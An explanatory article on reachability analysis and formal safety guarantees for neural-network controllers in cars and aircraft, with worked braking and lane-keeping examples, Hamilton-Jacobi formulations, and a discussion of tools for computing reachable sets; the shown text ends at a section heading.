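# Safety guarantees for learned controllers in cars and aircraft: what reachability analysis can and cannot certify

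## Learned controllers, reachable sets and assurance cases

Reachability analysis computes every state a moving system could reach, given a model of how the system moves and a limit on the outside influences acting on it. Engineers use it to prove that a car stays in its lane, or that two aircraft keep apart, in every case the model allows, not only those someone tried. The survey *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) cites work on it from 1971, but the use of reachability analysis on vehicles steered by neural networks is much more recent. When Xiang and Johnson presented a method for this in *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification for Neural Network Control Systems* (2018), they knew of hardly any earlier ones.

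### Learned controllers

A controller turns measurements into commands, such as how much to steer or brake. Engineers traditionally wrote the rule for doing this themselves, but a learned controller gets it from training. The rule is usually a neural network, a long chain of multiplications, additions and simple nonlinear functions with thousands or millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Much of the work on reachability concerns feedforward networks, which have no memory. Mathematically, such a network is a function, so the same measurements always produce the same command. An onboard computer evaluates the function at regular intervals and holds each command until the next one.

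Developers commonly train a learned controller in one of two ways. In imitation learning, they collect examples of good control, such as camera images paired with a human driver's steering, and a training procedure adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the examples. In reinforcement learning, the network issues commands, usually in a simulator, a scoring rule rates the outcomes, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to favour commands that lead to higher scores. Imitation learning gives little reason to trust the controller in situations far from its examples. Reinforcement learning produces a controller suited to the simulator and the scoring rule, which may not quite match the real road and the safety goal.

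A trained network can do several jobs in a car or aircraft. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, list perception tasks in aviation: finding the runway in a camera image, guiding a landing by sight, and spotting debris on the tarmac. Other networks plan a path, advise a pilot, or control the steering and throttle directly. Some driving systems use a single vision-language-action (VLA) model for most of the processing from camera images and language to driving actions. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (2026) is about this design.

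The field's favourite example of a learned controller in an advisory role comes from ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft. Its designers computed the best advice for each encounter in advance and stored it in a table. The raw table takes up hundreds of gigabytes, while the latest variants of one flight management computer have 512 megabytes of memory, so researchers trained small networks to imitate the table. In HCAS, a simplified open-source version for horizontal manoeuvres, the network takes in the geometry of the encounter and picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A wrong advisory could turn an aircraft towards the one it is meant to avoid.

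### Why tests and software audits fall short

Test driving can build confidence in a learned controller, but demonstrating a low fatality rate this way takes hundreds of millions of miles. If a car gets through any given mile without failure with probability R, it gets through n miles with probability Rⁿ, and n failure-free miles support the claim that the per-mile probability is at least R with confidence 1 − Rⁿ. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this formula to the American fatality rate for human drivers, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 per cent confidence that they do no worse, cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Estimating that rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles. A bigger fleet would cover these distances sooner,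 but on public roads and after the decision to release the cars.

Aviation has a harder target. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. If ten copies were tested continuously, the expected wait for the first failure would be more than 114,000 years.

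Developers of automated cars therefore rely on scenario-based testing, in which they deliberately choose dangerous situations. This often finds faults faster. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, point out that a coverage score doesn't measure the probability of a crash, so the remaining risk is unknown even when every planned scenario has passed. They also cite a study of large IBM systems in which over 60 per cent of the faults would each show up about once in 5,000 years of operation. Removing such faults lowers the bug count but hardly changes safety. Counting miles is also limited, because the statistics assume a constant failure rate and a software update can change it.

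Both methods leave the same gap, because a vehicle's state varies continuously and untested states lie between any two tested ones. Inferring a network's behavior in those states from the tested ones is risky because, as Xiang and Johnson note, even a well-trained network can react wrongly to a slight change in its input.

Aviation deals with the limits of testing conventional software by auditing how engineers build it. Under the airborne software standard DO-178C, engineers break each requirement into smaller ones, down to the code, and must be able to trace every piece of code back to a requirement that justifies it. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says that when the implementation is learned, "those links are broken". The lowest-level requirements would have to be the network itself, which consists of thousands of weights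 used in basic arithmetic, and nobody can state the purpose of each weight. The usual analysis of failure modes is also harder, because the designer may be unable to identify anomalous behaviour in advance.

Christensen and colleagues also note that machine learning proceeds by repeated trial on data, whereas aviation standards require documentation and approval at set stages. Researchers have shown that conventional assurance can work for selected networks, such as one that classifies runway signs, up to the middle of aviation's five levels of criticality, but it does not work above that level. Standards bodies have known of the problem since at least 2021, when SAE International published *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems: Statement of Concerns*. The European regulator's draft guidance did not cover reinforcement learning until June 2026, when EASA (2026) opened it for comment.

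A proof about behaviour sidesteps part of this difficulty, because it doesn't require anyone to explain a weight.

### A set of states spreading over time

The plant is the physical system under control, along with the equations that model it. The closed loop is the controller and plant together, each acting on the other over time. A disturbance is any influence on the motion that the controller does not choose, such as wind, road friction, errors in the model or another driver's actions. The analyst assumes a disturbance bound, which is a set of values that the disturbance will never leave.

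In a simple example, a car drives along a straight road, and the only quantity tracked is its offset from the centre of the lane. At each step the controller halves the offset, and the wind then pushes the car up to 20 cm to either side. If the car starts within 30 cm of the centre, it is within 35 cm after one step, 37.5 cm after two and 38.75 cm after three. The range of possible positions keeps widening by smaller amounts, approaching 40 cm on either side. If the tyres meet the lane marking at an offset of 42 cm, the car never touches it. This short calculation covers infinitely many starting points and sequences of gusts.

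Each of those strips is a forward reachable set, which contains all the states the closed loop can be in at a given time, from a given set of starting states. For a real vehicle, the state also includes speed, heading and more, so the strip becomes a many-dimensional shape that stretches and bends as it moves. The computation needed grows steeply with the number of dimensions, and *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) aims to reduce this obstacle.

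Nobody can compute the exact reachable set for most systems of interest. The tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes the standard alternative, which is to compute a simpler set, called an over-approximation, that is certain to contain the true one, and then use it as the starting point for the next step. If the over-approximation contains no unsafe states, neither does the true set, and the proof holds.

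If the computed strips cross the lane marking, the car may still be safe. Suppose a tool cannot calculate the lane-keeping network's output exactly and adds 2 cm at each step to cover the error. Its strips reach 37 cm, then 40.5 cm, then 42.25 cm, which is over the marking, though the car itself never gets there. The tool has neither proved safety nor found a danger. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* reports that early attempts to combine network analysis with plant analysis often suffered from large errors of this kind.

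### Three questions that sound alike

Published results on "verified" neural networks answer at least three different questions:

1. Does the network obey a rule about its own outputs?
2. Does this controller keep this plant safe?
3. Does any safe action exist from this state?

A rule about a network's outputs does not involve the plant. For example, a rule might require that the network never advise a left turn when the intruder is close on the left. In Safety Nets, Christensen and colleagues carry out an especially complete check of this kind. They run the trained network on every grid point in the collision avoidance table, find that the better designs reproduce at least 97 per cent of the table, and store the remaining entries in a small correction table. The combination then agrees with the original at every grid point. This check cannot establish whether two aircraft that follow the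 original table actually miss each other. It also cannot establish what happens between grid points, which depends on how the system rounds its inputs.

A controller for the lane-keeping car can obey the rule "always steer back towards the centre" and still make the car swing further from the centre at every step. If it removes two and a half times the offset each time, the car goes from 30 cm on one side to 45 cm on the other, and then to 67.5 cm on the first side, even without wind. Only an analysis of the closed loop catches this. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, a workshop report (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), likewise distinguishes neural network verification, which checks a trained network against a specification, from the verification of neural network control systems, where the specification concerns the states of a plant model.

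Whether a safe action exists in a given state does not depend on the network. A car travelling at 30 metres per second that can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs about 56 metres to stop. If a stationary lorry is 40 metres ahead and there is no room to swerve, no controller, learned or otherwise, can avoid the crash. The backward reachable tube is the set of all states from which the worst allowed disturbance can force a failure within a given time, whatever the controller does. Engineers use it to decide when a fallback controller must step in. The network may still choose a bad action from a state outside the tube, even though a good one exists.

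The method in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* also works backward from a target, but with the network fixed as the controller, so it still analyzes one controller on one plant.

### The assurance case and what a proof borrows

A proof about a closed loop is one piece of a larger document, the assurance case. *Understanding, Implementing, and Supporting Security Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Domains* (2025) quotes the definition from the Goal Structuring Notation standard: "a reasoned and compelling argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. The notation represents such cases as diagrams. An assurance case for safety is also called a safety case. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) insists on an explicit argument, since test reports and proofs alone don't show how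 they together support the claim.

For the lane-keeping car, the claim might be that this model, with this version of the network, stays in its lane on dry motorways in moderate wind. Those conditions are part of its operational design domain, the conditions engineers design and approve it for. The argument splits the claim into smaller ones about motion, sensors, software and so on. The evidence includes the reachability proof, wind measurements and sensor tests. The assumptions, including the 20 cm, are written out so that a sceptical reader can challenge them.

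*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) cautions against pooling evidence that shares a common cause of failure or that is valid under different conditions. For example, a proof that covers winds up to a certain speed and a test record from calmer days do not together support a stronger claim about storms. According to Farrell and colleagues, how to combine results from different verification methods into a single defensible argument is still an open question.

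In an assurance case, the conclusion of a reachability proof depends on five conditions that need evidence from outside the proof: the plant model is valid, the disturbance stays within its bound, the sensing is correct, "unsafe" is defined correctly, and the onboard software matches the network in the analysis.

The most familiar worry is that the model may not match the real system. In the open-source HCAS, both aircraft fly at a constant 200 feet per second, so even a flawless proof about that model doesn't cover an intruder that accelerates. Farrell and colleagues describe experiments with a robot arm for grasping space debris, where requirements that seemed to be met in simulation ran into the limits of the hardware.

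The disturbance bound probably deserves more suspicion than it gets. In the lane example, the safety proof fails above 21 cm per step, because any stronger push eventually carries the car over the marking. The analyst cannot tell from the calculation whether gusts that strong are rare or common. If the bound is too small, real weather can exceed it and void the proof, but if it is too large, nothing can be proved. The analyst therefore needs measurements and a demonstration of conformance, meaning that every measured behaviour of the real vehicle lies within what the model and its bound allow. Wind records can help set the bound for gusts, but how another driver brakes or swerves has no obvious limit short of what that driver's car can physically do.

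Reachability analyses tend to idealize sensing. In Xiang and Johnson's equations, the network receives an exact function of the true state, which is reasonable for some instruments but not for a camera. No one has a formula that turns a car's position into the image its camera will record in low sun on a wet road. Analysts can treat the perception error as another bounded disturbance or build a model of the camera, but either approach adds an assumption. Researchers also haven't settled how to define correct vision, and Farrell and colleagues call for new specification languages to do so.

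Then someone has to specify the unsafe region. If it includes everything beyond the lane marking, a car that leaves its lane to avoid hitting a child counts as unsafe. Some requirements cannot be expressed as a region, such as the workshop's example of being polite and letting people pass "when culturally appropriate". The definition also includes a time span, so a proof that covers ten seconds does not guarantee safety after that.

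The network that runs on the aircraft is not quite the one developers trained on a workstation, because a different processor may round numbers differently or add them in another order, which can change the result. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), a study from Airbus Helicopters and the French laboratory ONERA, defines four levels of faithfulness to the trained network, from using the same mathematical formula to producing bit-for-bit identical outputs. Where outputs need not be identical, the study proposes an error budget. If the permitted error is 5 units and the trained network's worst error on the test data is 3, the on-board version's output may differ from the trained network's by up to 2.

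That reasoning works for requirements that engineers check on a dataset. A reachability proof covers every state in a region, so engineers must also bound the difference between the two versions over the whole region and widen the network's output set to match. The proof also applies only to one set of weights. The FAA separates learned systems, which stay fixed in operation, from learning systems, which keep changing, and it expects each new version of even a learned system to go through safety assurance again.

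## What a reachability proof establishes

The lane-keeping calculation ran forward in time, pushing a whole set of starting positions through the model step by step. Reachability analysis can also run backward, from the failures to the states that lead to them. The two directions establish different things, and confusing them makes it easy to claim more than a proof supports.

### Forward from the starting states

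Let x stand for the state, u for the control and d for the disturbance, and let f(x, u, d) be the state one time step later. With a trained network π in control, u = π(x). If X₀ is the set of starting states, the forward reachable sets follow from a simple recursion:

R₀ = X₀, and Rₜ₊₁ = all values of f(x, π(x), d) with x in Rₜ and d within the disturbance bound.

*Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Everett, Habibi and How, 2021) applies this recursion to networks that control plants with linear equations of motion. It also allows a bounded error in the measurements, so the network may act on a slightly wrong reading, and assumes nothing about how the errors are distributed within their limits.

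Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a fixed obstacle. Its brakes can slow it by up to 6 m/s², while a disturbance can accelerate it forward by up to D m/s². A downhill gradient of about 10 per cent is equivalent to D = 1, and a road slippery enough to reduce braking by a third to D = 2.

Suppose training has produced a network that always brakes at 5 m/s² here, perhaps because the scoring rule penalized harsh stops. Let D be 1, and let the car start between 52 and 55 metres from the obstacle. After one second its speed is between 15 and 16 m/s and the gap is between 34 and 37.5 metres. After two seconds the speed is between 10 and 12 m/s and the gap is between 20 and 25 metres. For every starting gap from 52 to 55 metres, and however the push varies between 0 and 1, the car stops within five seconds, at least 2 metres short of the obstacle.

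### Backward from the obstacle

The forward calculation needs a specific controller. To find out what any controller could achieve, *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) treats the control and the disturbance as players in a game. The control steers the state away from failure, and the disturbance steers it towards failure.

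Time is now continuous, so f(x, u, d) is the rate at which the state changes. The car's state is the gap s and the speed v. The gap shrinks at rate v, and the speed changes at rate d − u, where u is between 0 and 6 and d is between 0 and D. Once the car has stopped, the brakes hold it.

The game needs a measure of how far the state is from failure. This is the function l(x), which is positive in safe states and zero or negative in failed ones. For the car, l is simply the gap s. The value function V(x, t) is the smallest margin l that will occur between time t and the end of the analysis, T, under the best control and the worst disturbance. It solves the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation, which Bansal (2020), in *Safe and Data-Efficient Learning for Robotics*, writes in this form:

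min{ ∂V/∂t + max_u min_d ∇V·f(x, u, d), l(x) − V } = 0, with V(x, T) = l(x).

Here ∂V/∂t is the rate at which V changes with time when the state is held fixed. The gradient ∇V lists how steeply V changes with each state variable, so ∇V·f is the rate at which the vehicle's motion changes V. The control u is chosen to make that rate as large as possible, assuming that for each u the disturbance d takes the value that makes it as small as possible. The horizon ends at time T, so the smallest future margin at that point is the current one.

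The equation comes from looking a short time δ ahead. The smallest margin from now on is either the margin at this moment, l(x), or the smallest margin from t + δ onward, whichever is less:

V(x, t) = min{ l(x), max_u min_d V(x + fδ, t + δ) }.

For small δ, V at the next state is roughly V(x, t) + δ(∂V/∂t + ∇V·f). Subtracting V(x, t) from both sides leaves two terms whose minimum must be zero, and δ drops out because it is positive. So in every state either the worst moment is now, and V = l, or it lies ahead, and V stays constant as both players make their best moves. Without the term l(x) − V, a car could drive through a narrow obstacle, come out on the far side before T and count as safe. Mitchell and colleagues get the same effect with a slightly different equation, ∂V/∂t + min{0, max_u min_d ∇V·f} = 0.

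The states with V ≤ 0 make up the backward reachable tube. For the car, if the analysis runs long enough for it to stop, the solution is

V = s − v²/(2(6 − D)).

Substitution confirms this. V doesn't depend on time, so ∂V/∂t = 0. Its partial derivatives are 1 with respect to the gap and −v/(6 − D) with respect to speed, so ∇V·f = −v + v(u − d)/(6 − D). With the best control, u = 6, and the worst disturbance, d = D, this equals zero. The tube therefore contains every state in which the gap is no more than v²/(2(6 − D)), which is the braking distance when the disturbance reduces the maximum deceleration from 6 to 6 − D.

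| D (m/s²) | Gap needed at 20 m/s | Outcome if full braking starts at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3 m | stops with 6.7 m to spare |
| 1 | 40 m | stops just at the obstacle |
| 2 | 50 m | hits it at 8.9 m/s |
| 4 | 100 m | hits it at 15.5 m/s |
| 6 or more | no gap is enough | hits it at 20 m/s or more |

An analyst who assumes D = 1 will certify the car at 40 metres (strictly, slightly more, since touching the obstacle counts as failure). The calculation is correct, but if the push is really 2, the brakes achieve a net 4 m/s², and the square of the impact speed is 20² − 2 × 4 × 40 = 80. The car hits the obstacle at about 8.9 m/s, with a fifth of its original kinetic energy. Small errors in the bound matter more than one might guess, because the impact speed grows with the square root of the excess. Even a push of 1.1 causes a collision at 2.8 m/s.

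The order of max and min determines what information each player has when it chooses. Mitchell and colleagues consider four arrangements. If both players had to commit to a complete plan in advance, the control could never react to anything, which is a poor model of a car with sensors. If the disturbance knew the control's future moves, it would have information that a real disturbance such as wind does not. Letting both players react to the current state would match real controllers best, but it is hard to turn into an equation of this type. They choose non-anticipative strategies, under which the disturbance can respond to the control's past and present actions but not its future ones.

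This gives the disturbance a slight advantage, so the computed tube may be too large but never too small. The CMU Intent Lab, a robotics group at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that the advantage disappears when control and disturbance enter the equations in separate terms. The braking car meets this condition, since control and disturbance affect it only through the difference d − u.

*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) closes a small gap in the 2005 theorem by adding a convexity condition. If the disturbance can produce two different velocities, it must also be able to produce every velocity in between. In the paper's counterexample, the disturbance can only push fully left or fully right, and the obstacle is a single point straight ahead. The equation gives V = 0, which should mean that the disturbance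 can force a collision. But the disturbance must push the state off the line to the obstacle at some moment, and the control can then keep it off. The condition holds automatically when the disturbance enters linearly and its bound is convex, as in the braking example. Hirsch and colleagues think practitioners need not worry much about the gap.

### Which set certifies what

The network that always brakes at 5 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop when D is 1, although the boundary of the tube lies at 40. A car 45 metres away is correctly outside the tube, because full braking would stop it with 5 metres left. But with this network in control, the worst push makes the car hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s. Only the forward set, or some other analysis with the network in the loop, reveals this collision.

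Being inside the tube also does not mean that a crash is certain. At 38 metres the car is inside the tube for D = 1, so it is no longer guaranteed to stop in time, but on a level road it can stop in 33.3 metres.

The value function does supply its own controller, which always applies the u that attains the maximum in the equation. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, point out that some safe control always exists outside the tube, but that on the boundary the vehicle has to apply the right one. At 60 metres the braking car can briefly apply any control, but at 40 it has to brake fully.

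Mitchell shows in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* that forward and backward calculations are equally valid when the only free input is adversarial, as it is once the network is fixed. Only the backward tube, however, always gives the right answer when the question is whether some control can keep the system safe.

One example in that paper shows how a plausible forward test fails. A vehicle moves right at speed 1 and can also move up or down at up to speed 1. It starts somewhere in a box, and an obstacle begins 3 units beyond the box's right edge. If the obstacle extends 2 units above and below the centre line, the vehicle can always get around it, because it has time to move 3 units up or down. If the obstacle extends 4 units each way, the vehicle sometimes can't avoid it.

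The forward test computes the states that the vehicle reaches under every control and checks whether any lie in the obstacle. It gives a false alarm for the small obstacle when the starting box is tall, and misses the danger from the large obstacle when the box is short. The problem is that the test counts a state as unavoidable if every control leads there from some starting point, even if that point differs from one control to the next.

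Backward calculations tend to magnify numerical errors, especially in systems that settle quickly. The lane-keeping controller halves the car's offset at every step, so each step calculated backward doubles the offset and any error in it. An error of one millimetre grows to about a metre in ten steps.

### Grids and horizons

The braking car's tube can be described by a formula, but most vehicles' tubes cannot. The standard method stores V at the points of a grid that covers the state space and works back from T in small time steps. With 51 points per variable, the grid has 2,601 points for two variables, 132,651 for three and 6.8 million for four. A car model that tracks two position coordinates, heading, speed, rate of turn and sideways slip has six variables, so its grid has 17.6 billion points. At four bytes a point, a single copy of V takes up about 70 gigabytes.

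In 2005 Mitchell and colleagues could study systems of up to three variables interactively, while analysing four or five was slow but feasible. Weekly and Bayen's solver, running on a single workstation graphics processor, recomputes the tube for a three-variable pursuit problem 112 times a second. A four-variable problem takes 16 milliseconds with 31 grid points per variable. With 51 points it takes 0.22 seconds, nearly seven times as long as a controller that updates 30 times a second can allow. Weekly and Bayen note that their solver improves computing time only by a constant factor, so the time still grows exponentially with the number of variables.

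Some methods avoid computing on the full grid, but each has a drawback. Bansal splits some large problems into smaller overlapping ones, which makes it possible to analyze a ten-variable model of a quadrotor. The reassembled tube is sometimes exact, but it can be larger than the true one when the same disturbance acts on several of the parts. Other researchers train a neural network to approximate V, but that approximation then needs its own guarantee.

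Even where a grid fits in memory, the computed boundary is approximate and may err on the unsafe side. Mitchell and colleagues designed their method for accuracy and state that the error may have either sign. They tested it on a two-aircraft collision problem for which they could calculate about 240,000 boundary points exactly. The largest error was about one grid cell, and the average was under 3 per cent of a cell. If the braking car's grid had one-metre cells, the computed boundary could be 40 metres when the true one is 41. A strict proof therefore needs either an added margin or methods from the related field of viability theory, which fix the direction of the error but locate the boundary only to the nearest cell.

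The time horizon, rather than the grid, may make the result misleading. With D = 1 and full brakes, the car covers 30 metres in two seconds, so a two-second analysis puts the boundary at 30 metres. A car 35 metres from the obstacle passes the analysis because it doesn't reach the obstacle within two seconds, but it then hits the obstacle at 7.1 m/s.

Lengthening the horizon to four seconds moves the boundary out to 40 metres. Longer horizons move it no further, because the car has stopped by then. Once a tube stops growing, the states outside it form an invariant set: from each of them, some control keeps the vehicle within the set for ever, against any disturbance the bound allows. Forward analysis can also identify an invariant set. For example, the strip extending 40 cm either side of the lane's centre is invariant under the lane-keeping controller, because the controller halves a 40 cm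 offset to 20 cm and a gust adds at most another 20 cm.

Some tubes keep growing for as long as the horizon is extended. If D is 6, the brakes and the push cancel out, and each extra second of horizon adds another 20 metres. A ten-second analysis would certify a car 201 metres away, which is correct for those ten seconds but doesn't help the driver, because the car could crash just afterwards. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, notes that invariance guarantees also depend on the disturbance bound. Since these guarantees cover all future time, the bound must hold for all future time too.

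### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

Wind is not an adversary, so it seems odd to plan as though it were. Such planning also requires more road. Compared with preparing the braking car for D = 1, preparing it for D = 2 takes 10 metres more, and preparing it for D = 4 takes 60 metres more. *Contingency Planning* makes the general point that conservatism confines a vehicle to a smaller operating region and can make it less efficient.

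Worst-case bounds are most restrictive when the disturbance is another person. *Safety with Agency* (2025), a paper on driver assistance in motor racing, observes that early methods guarded against the worst decisions people could make, which may make robots overly conservative. On an ordinary road, an oncoming car two metres to the side that can accelerate sideways at 4 m/s² could be in the way within one second. If the bound includes everything that car can physically do, the safety case fails as soon as the two cars pass each other on a two-lane road.

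Defenders of worst-case analysis reply that it doesn't assume malice. Bansal explains that "out of all possible disturbances there will be one" that happens to be the worst for the control chosen, even though the disturbance is not really reacting to the controller. For example, the braking car's worst disturbance is a constant push, which a long hill produces. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) adds that if engineers are pessimistic about every assumption they can't justify, their conclusion holds in many possible versions of the real world, so they don't need to know which one they are in.

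There is some evidence that the pessimism can be mild in practice. Mitchell and colleagues used flight data from the air traffic centre responsible for northern California and Nevada to check whether one aircraft in a pair was inside the other's precomputed tube, meaning that it could force the two to within five nautical miles of each other. In about 1,600 cases, the method detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. High-altitude traffic is a favourable setting, though, because simple equations predict it well and the aircraft have a lot of room.

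The same paper calls its treatment "robust, if potentially pessimistic" because the equation lets the disturbance jump from one value to another at any instant. That suits gusts, but a car's unknown weight stays practically the same for a whole trip, so the analysis guards against changes in weight that cannot happen. This does not make the braking example more pessimistic, since the worst push there is constant anyway. It matters more where a disturbance does most damage by changing direction in time with the vehicle's own swaying.

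So the defence works for disturbances that could occur, and the complaint is fair about the rest. The remaining dispute is mostly about which disturbances the bound should include, which is a matter for measurement. *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026) counts the disturbance bound as part of the operational design domain, along with the equations of motion and the perception system. It proposes a safety filter that becomes more conservative as confidence falls, so that the vehicle gives up less performance within its design domain and keeps the more cautious protection outside it.

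### Noise without a limit

A more radical response to criticism that the analysis is pessimistic is to drop the bound on the disturbance and describe it with probabilities. Many standard noise models allow disturbances of any size, though large ones are rare. Absolute guarantees then become very hard to obtain, and one published theorem giving such guarantees turned out to be false.

The theorem concerns a barrier function h, which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The controller must never let h fall at a rate greater than a fixed multiple of h. Without noise, this keeps the system safe because h can approach zero but never reach it. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2020) applied the rule to the average rate of change of h in a noisy system and concluded that the system stays safe with probability 1.

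*Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) refutes this with one of the simplest noisy systems. A particle undergoes Brownian motion, the random jitter produced by countless tiny independent kicks, and is safe while its position is positive. If h is the position, its average doesn't change, so the rule holds everywhere in the safe set and the theorem implies that the particle never leaves. In fact, the distribution of its possible positions is a bell curve that keeps widening around the starting point. A particle that starts one unit from the edge has a 32 per cent chance of crossing it within one unit of time, and a 92 per cent chance within a hundred.

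The original proof divided time into intervals that ended whenever h crossed a chosen level, and dealt with them one by one. But Brownian motion recrosses a level infinitely often in an instant, so all the intervals collapse into a single moment and the proof covers no time after that moment. Five later papers cited by So and colleagues used the guarantee.

They also derive a condition that does rule out crossing the edge. The average push away from the edge, divided by the variance of the noise, must grow at least as fast as 1/(2h) as h falls to zero. A push that grows without limit can still be too weak. If the noise is constant, a push proportional to 1/√h becomes infinite at the edge but leaves some chance of crossing. Real brakes can slow a car by at most about 6 m/s². For a vehicle with limited controls, and noise that does not die away near the edge, no controller can reduce the chance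 of failure to zero.

The guarantee is then only a probability, usually over a limited time. *Control Barrier Functions for Stochastic Systems With Quantitative Evaluation of Probability* (Nishimura and Hoshino, 2022) proposes a barrier function that evaluates the chance of staying in the safe set. Suppose the push on the braking car is constant during each stop but varies between stops according to a normal distribution, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². A gap of 40 metres then fails in 2.3 per cent of stops and a gap of 50 metres in about one in 32,000, and no gap reduces the probability to zero. The 50-metre figure depends on pushes four standard deviations from the mean, which an engineer would hardly ever have observed.

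## Computing reachable sets for neural network controllers: results from tool competitions

To compute the forward recursion for a trained network and a bounded disturbance, a tool has to propagate a whole set of states through the network and then through the equations of motion at every control step. Both operations usually over-approximate the resulting set a little, and the errors can build up from step to step.

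### Why computed sets swell

The lane-keeping controller applies the correction u = −0.5x. Without wind, the next offset is x + u = 0.5x. If x starts in [−1, 1], the next offset lies in [−0.5, 0.5], and after ten steps the car is within about 0.001 of the centre.

Suppose a tool first computes the range of u, [−0.5, 0.5], and then adds it to the range of x to get [−1.5, 1.5]. This result includes the case x = 1 and u = 0.5, in which a car at the right-hand edge steers further right, something this controller never does. Each repetition multiplies the width by 1.5, so after ten steps the computed set is about ±58. Both original ranges were correct, but the tool added them as if the correction did not depend on the offset.

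Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) note in *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* that some earlier methods worked roughly like this, and they consider the results too conservative because a controller would hardly ever apply both of its extreme commands in the same state. The methods described below differ mainly in how much of the link between state and command they preserve.

### Through the network

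Each neuron in a network adds up its weighted inputs and applies a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The weighted sums are linear and therefore easy to handle, so the difficulty comes from ReLU's kink at zero.

A method called CROWN encloses the kink between two straight lines. If a neuron's input z is between −1 and 1, then ReLU(z) is never below 0.5z and never above 0.5z + 0.5. Two such neurons reproduce the lane-keeping rule exactly, as u = −0.5·ReLU(x) + 0.5·ReLU(−x). Replacing each neuron with its two lines gives

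−0.5x − 0.25 ≤ u ≤ −0.5x + 0.25.

These bounds still depend on x, so adding the offset puts the next state between 0.5x − 0.25 and 0.5x + 0.25, and therefore within [−0.75, 0.75]. This interval is wider than the true range, but it shrinks at every step and reaches about ±0.056 after ten.

In a deeper network, the error from the enclosing lines accumulates from layer to layer. Shen and Chou (2026) explain in *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* that CROWN limits this error by working backward from the output, so that the bounds take account of the later layers. When the plant also moves in discrete steps, the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* treats the network and plant as a single formula and bounds its output directly.

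Splitting the starting set can remove much of the remaining error. If a tool cuts [−1, 1] at zero and analyses the halves separately, each neuron stays on one side of its kink, so the lines fit exactly. Together, the two results give [−0.5, 0.5]. Everett and colleagues combined linear bounds with splitting and got results five times less conservative than the leading earlier method, in 1/150 of the computing time.

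The drawback of splitting is the number of pieces. Halving the range of each of 12 state variables makes 4,096 pieces, and cutting each range into eight makes about 69 billion. Tools therefore split only the variables that matter most.

### Through the equations of motion

With several state variables, the computed sets also grow because of the wrapping effect. Suppose the motion rotates a square of states by 45 degrees at each step. A tool that stores only upright boxes has to enclose each rotated box in a new one √2 times as wide. After eight steps, the true square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide as the square.

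Zonotopes avoid this problem. A zonotope is a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by an unknown number between −1 and 1. A rotation, or any other linear operation, changes only the centre and the vectors, so it causes no swelling. Shared unknowns also preserve the dependencies between quantities. If the offset is x = e and the bounded command is u = −0.5e + 0.25e′, their sum is 0.5e + 0.25e′, because the shared unknown e partly cancels. Trapiello, Combastel and Zolghadri (2023), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems using Symbolic Zonotopes and Polynotopes*, use shared unknowns to preserve linear dependencies between the network and the plant, and extend the method to polynomial dependencies.

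For most vehicles, the equations of motion are nonlinear and give rates of change instead of next states. Many tools handle these equations by building a Taylor model for each short time step. A Taylor model is a polynomial plus an interval that bounds the polynomial's error.

For example, suppose a quantity decays at a rate equal to its own value, ẋ = −x, from a starting value x₀ between −1 and 1. To find the polynomial, the tool substitutes a rough solution into the equation, integrates, and repeats. Two rounds give x₀(1 − t + t²/2). The tool then picks a trial error interval, such as ±0.001, adds it to the polynomial and integrates again. Over a step of 0.1 seconds, the new result differs from the polynomial by at most 0.00027. Since this is within the trial interval, the true solution must stay within ±0.001 of the polynomial for every starting value. If the difference had fallen outside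 the interval, the tool would have tried a larger one.

The complete calculation alternates between the network and the plant. At the start of each control period, the tool bounds the network's commands over the current set of states. It then adds the command as a state variable that stays constant, and advances the plant in many short steps until the controller's next reading.

Shen and Chou write that earlier tools of this type usually convert the Taylor model to plain intervals before analysing the network, which discards the dependencies between variables. Their method keeps the same linear form throughout. They compared it with immrax, which propagated intervals in this test, on a model of a quadrotor (a small aircraft with four rotors). The interval method was slightly faster, but in up to 95 per cent of cases its sets grew until the numbers overflowed.

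### Four tools and twelve benchmarks

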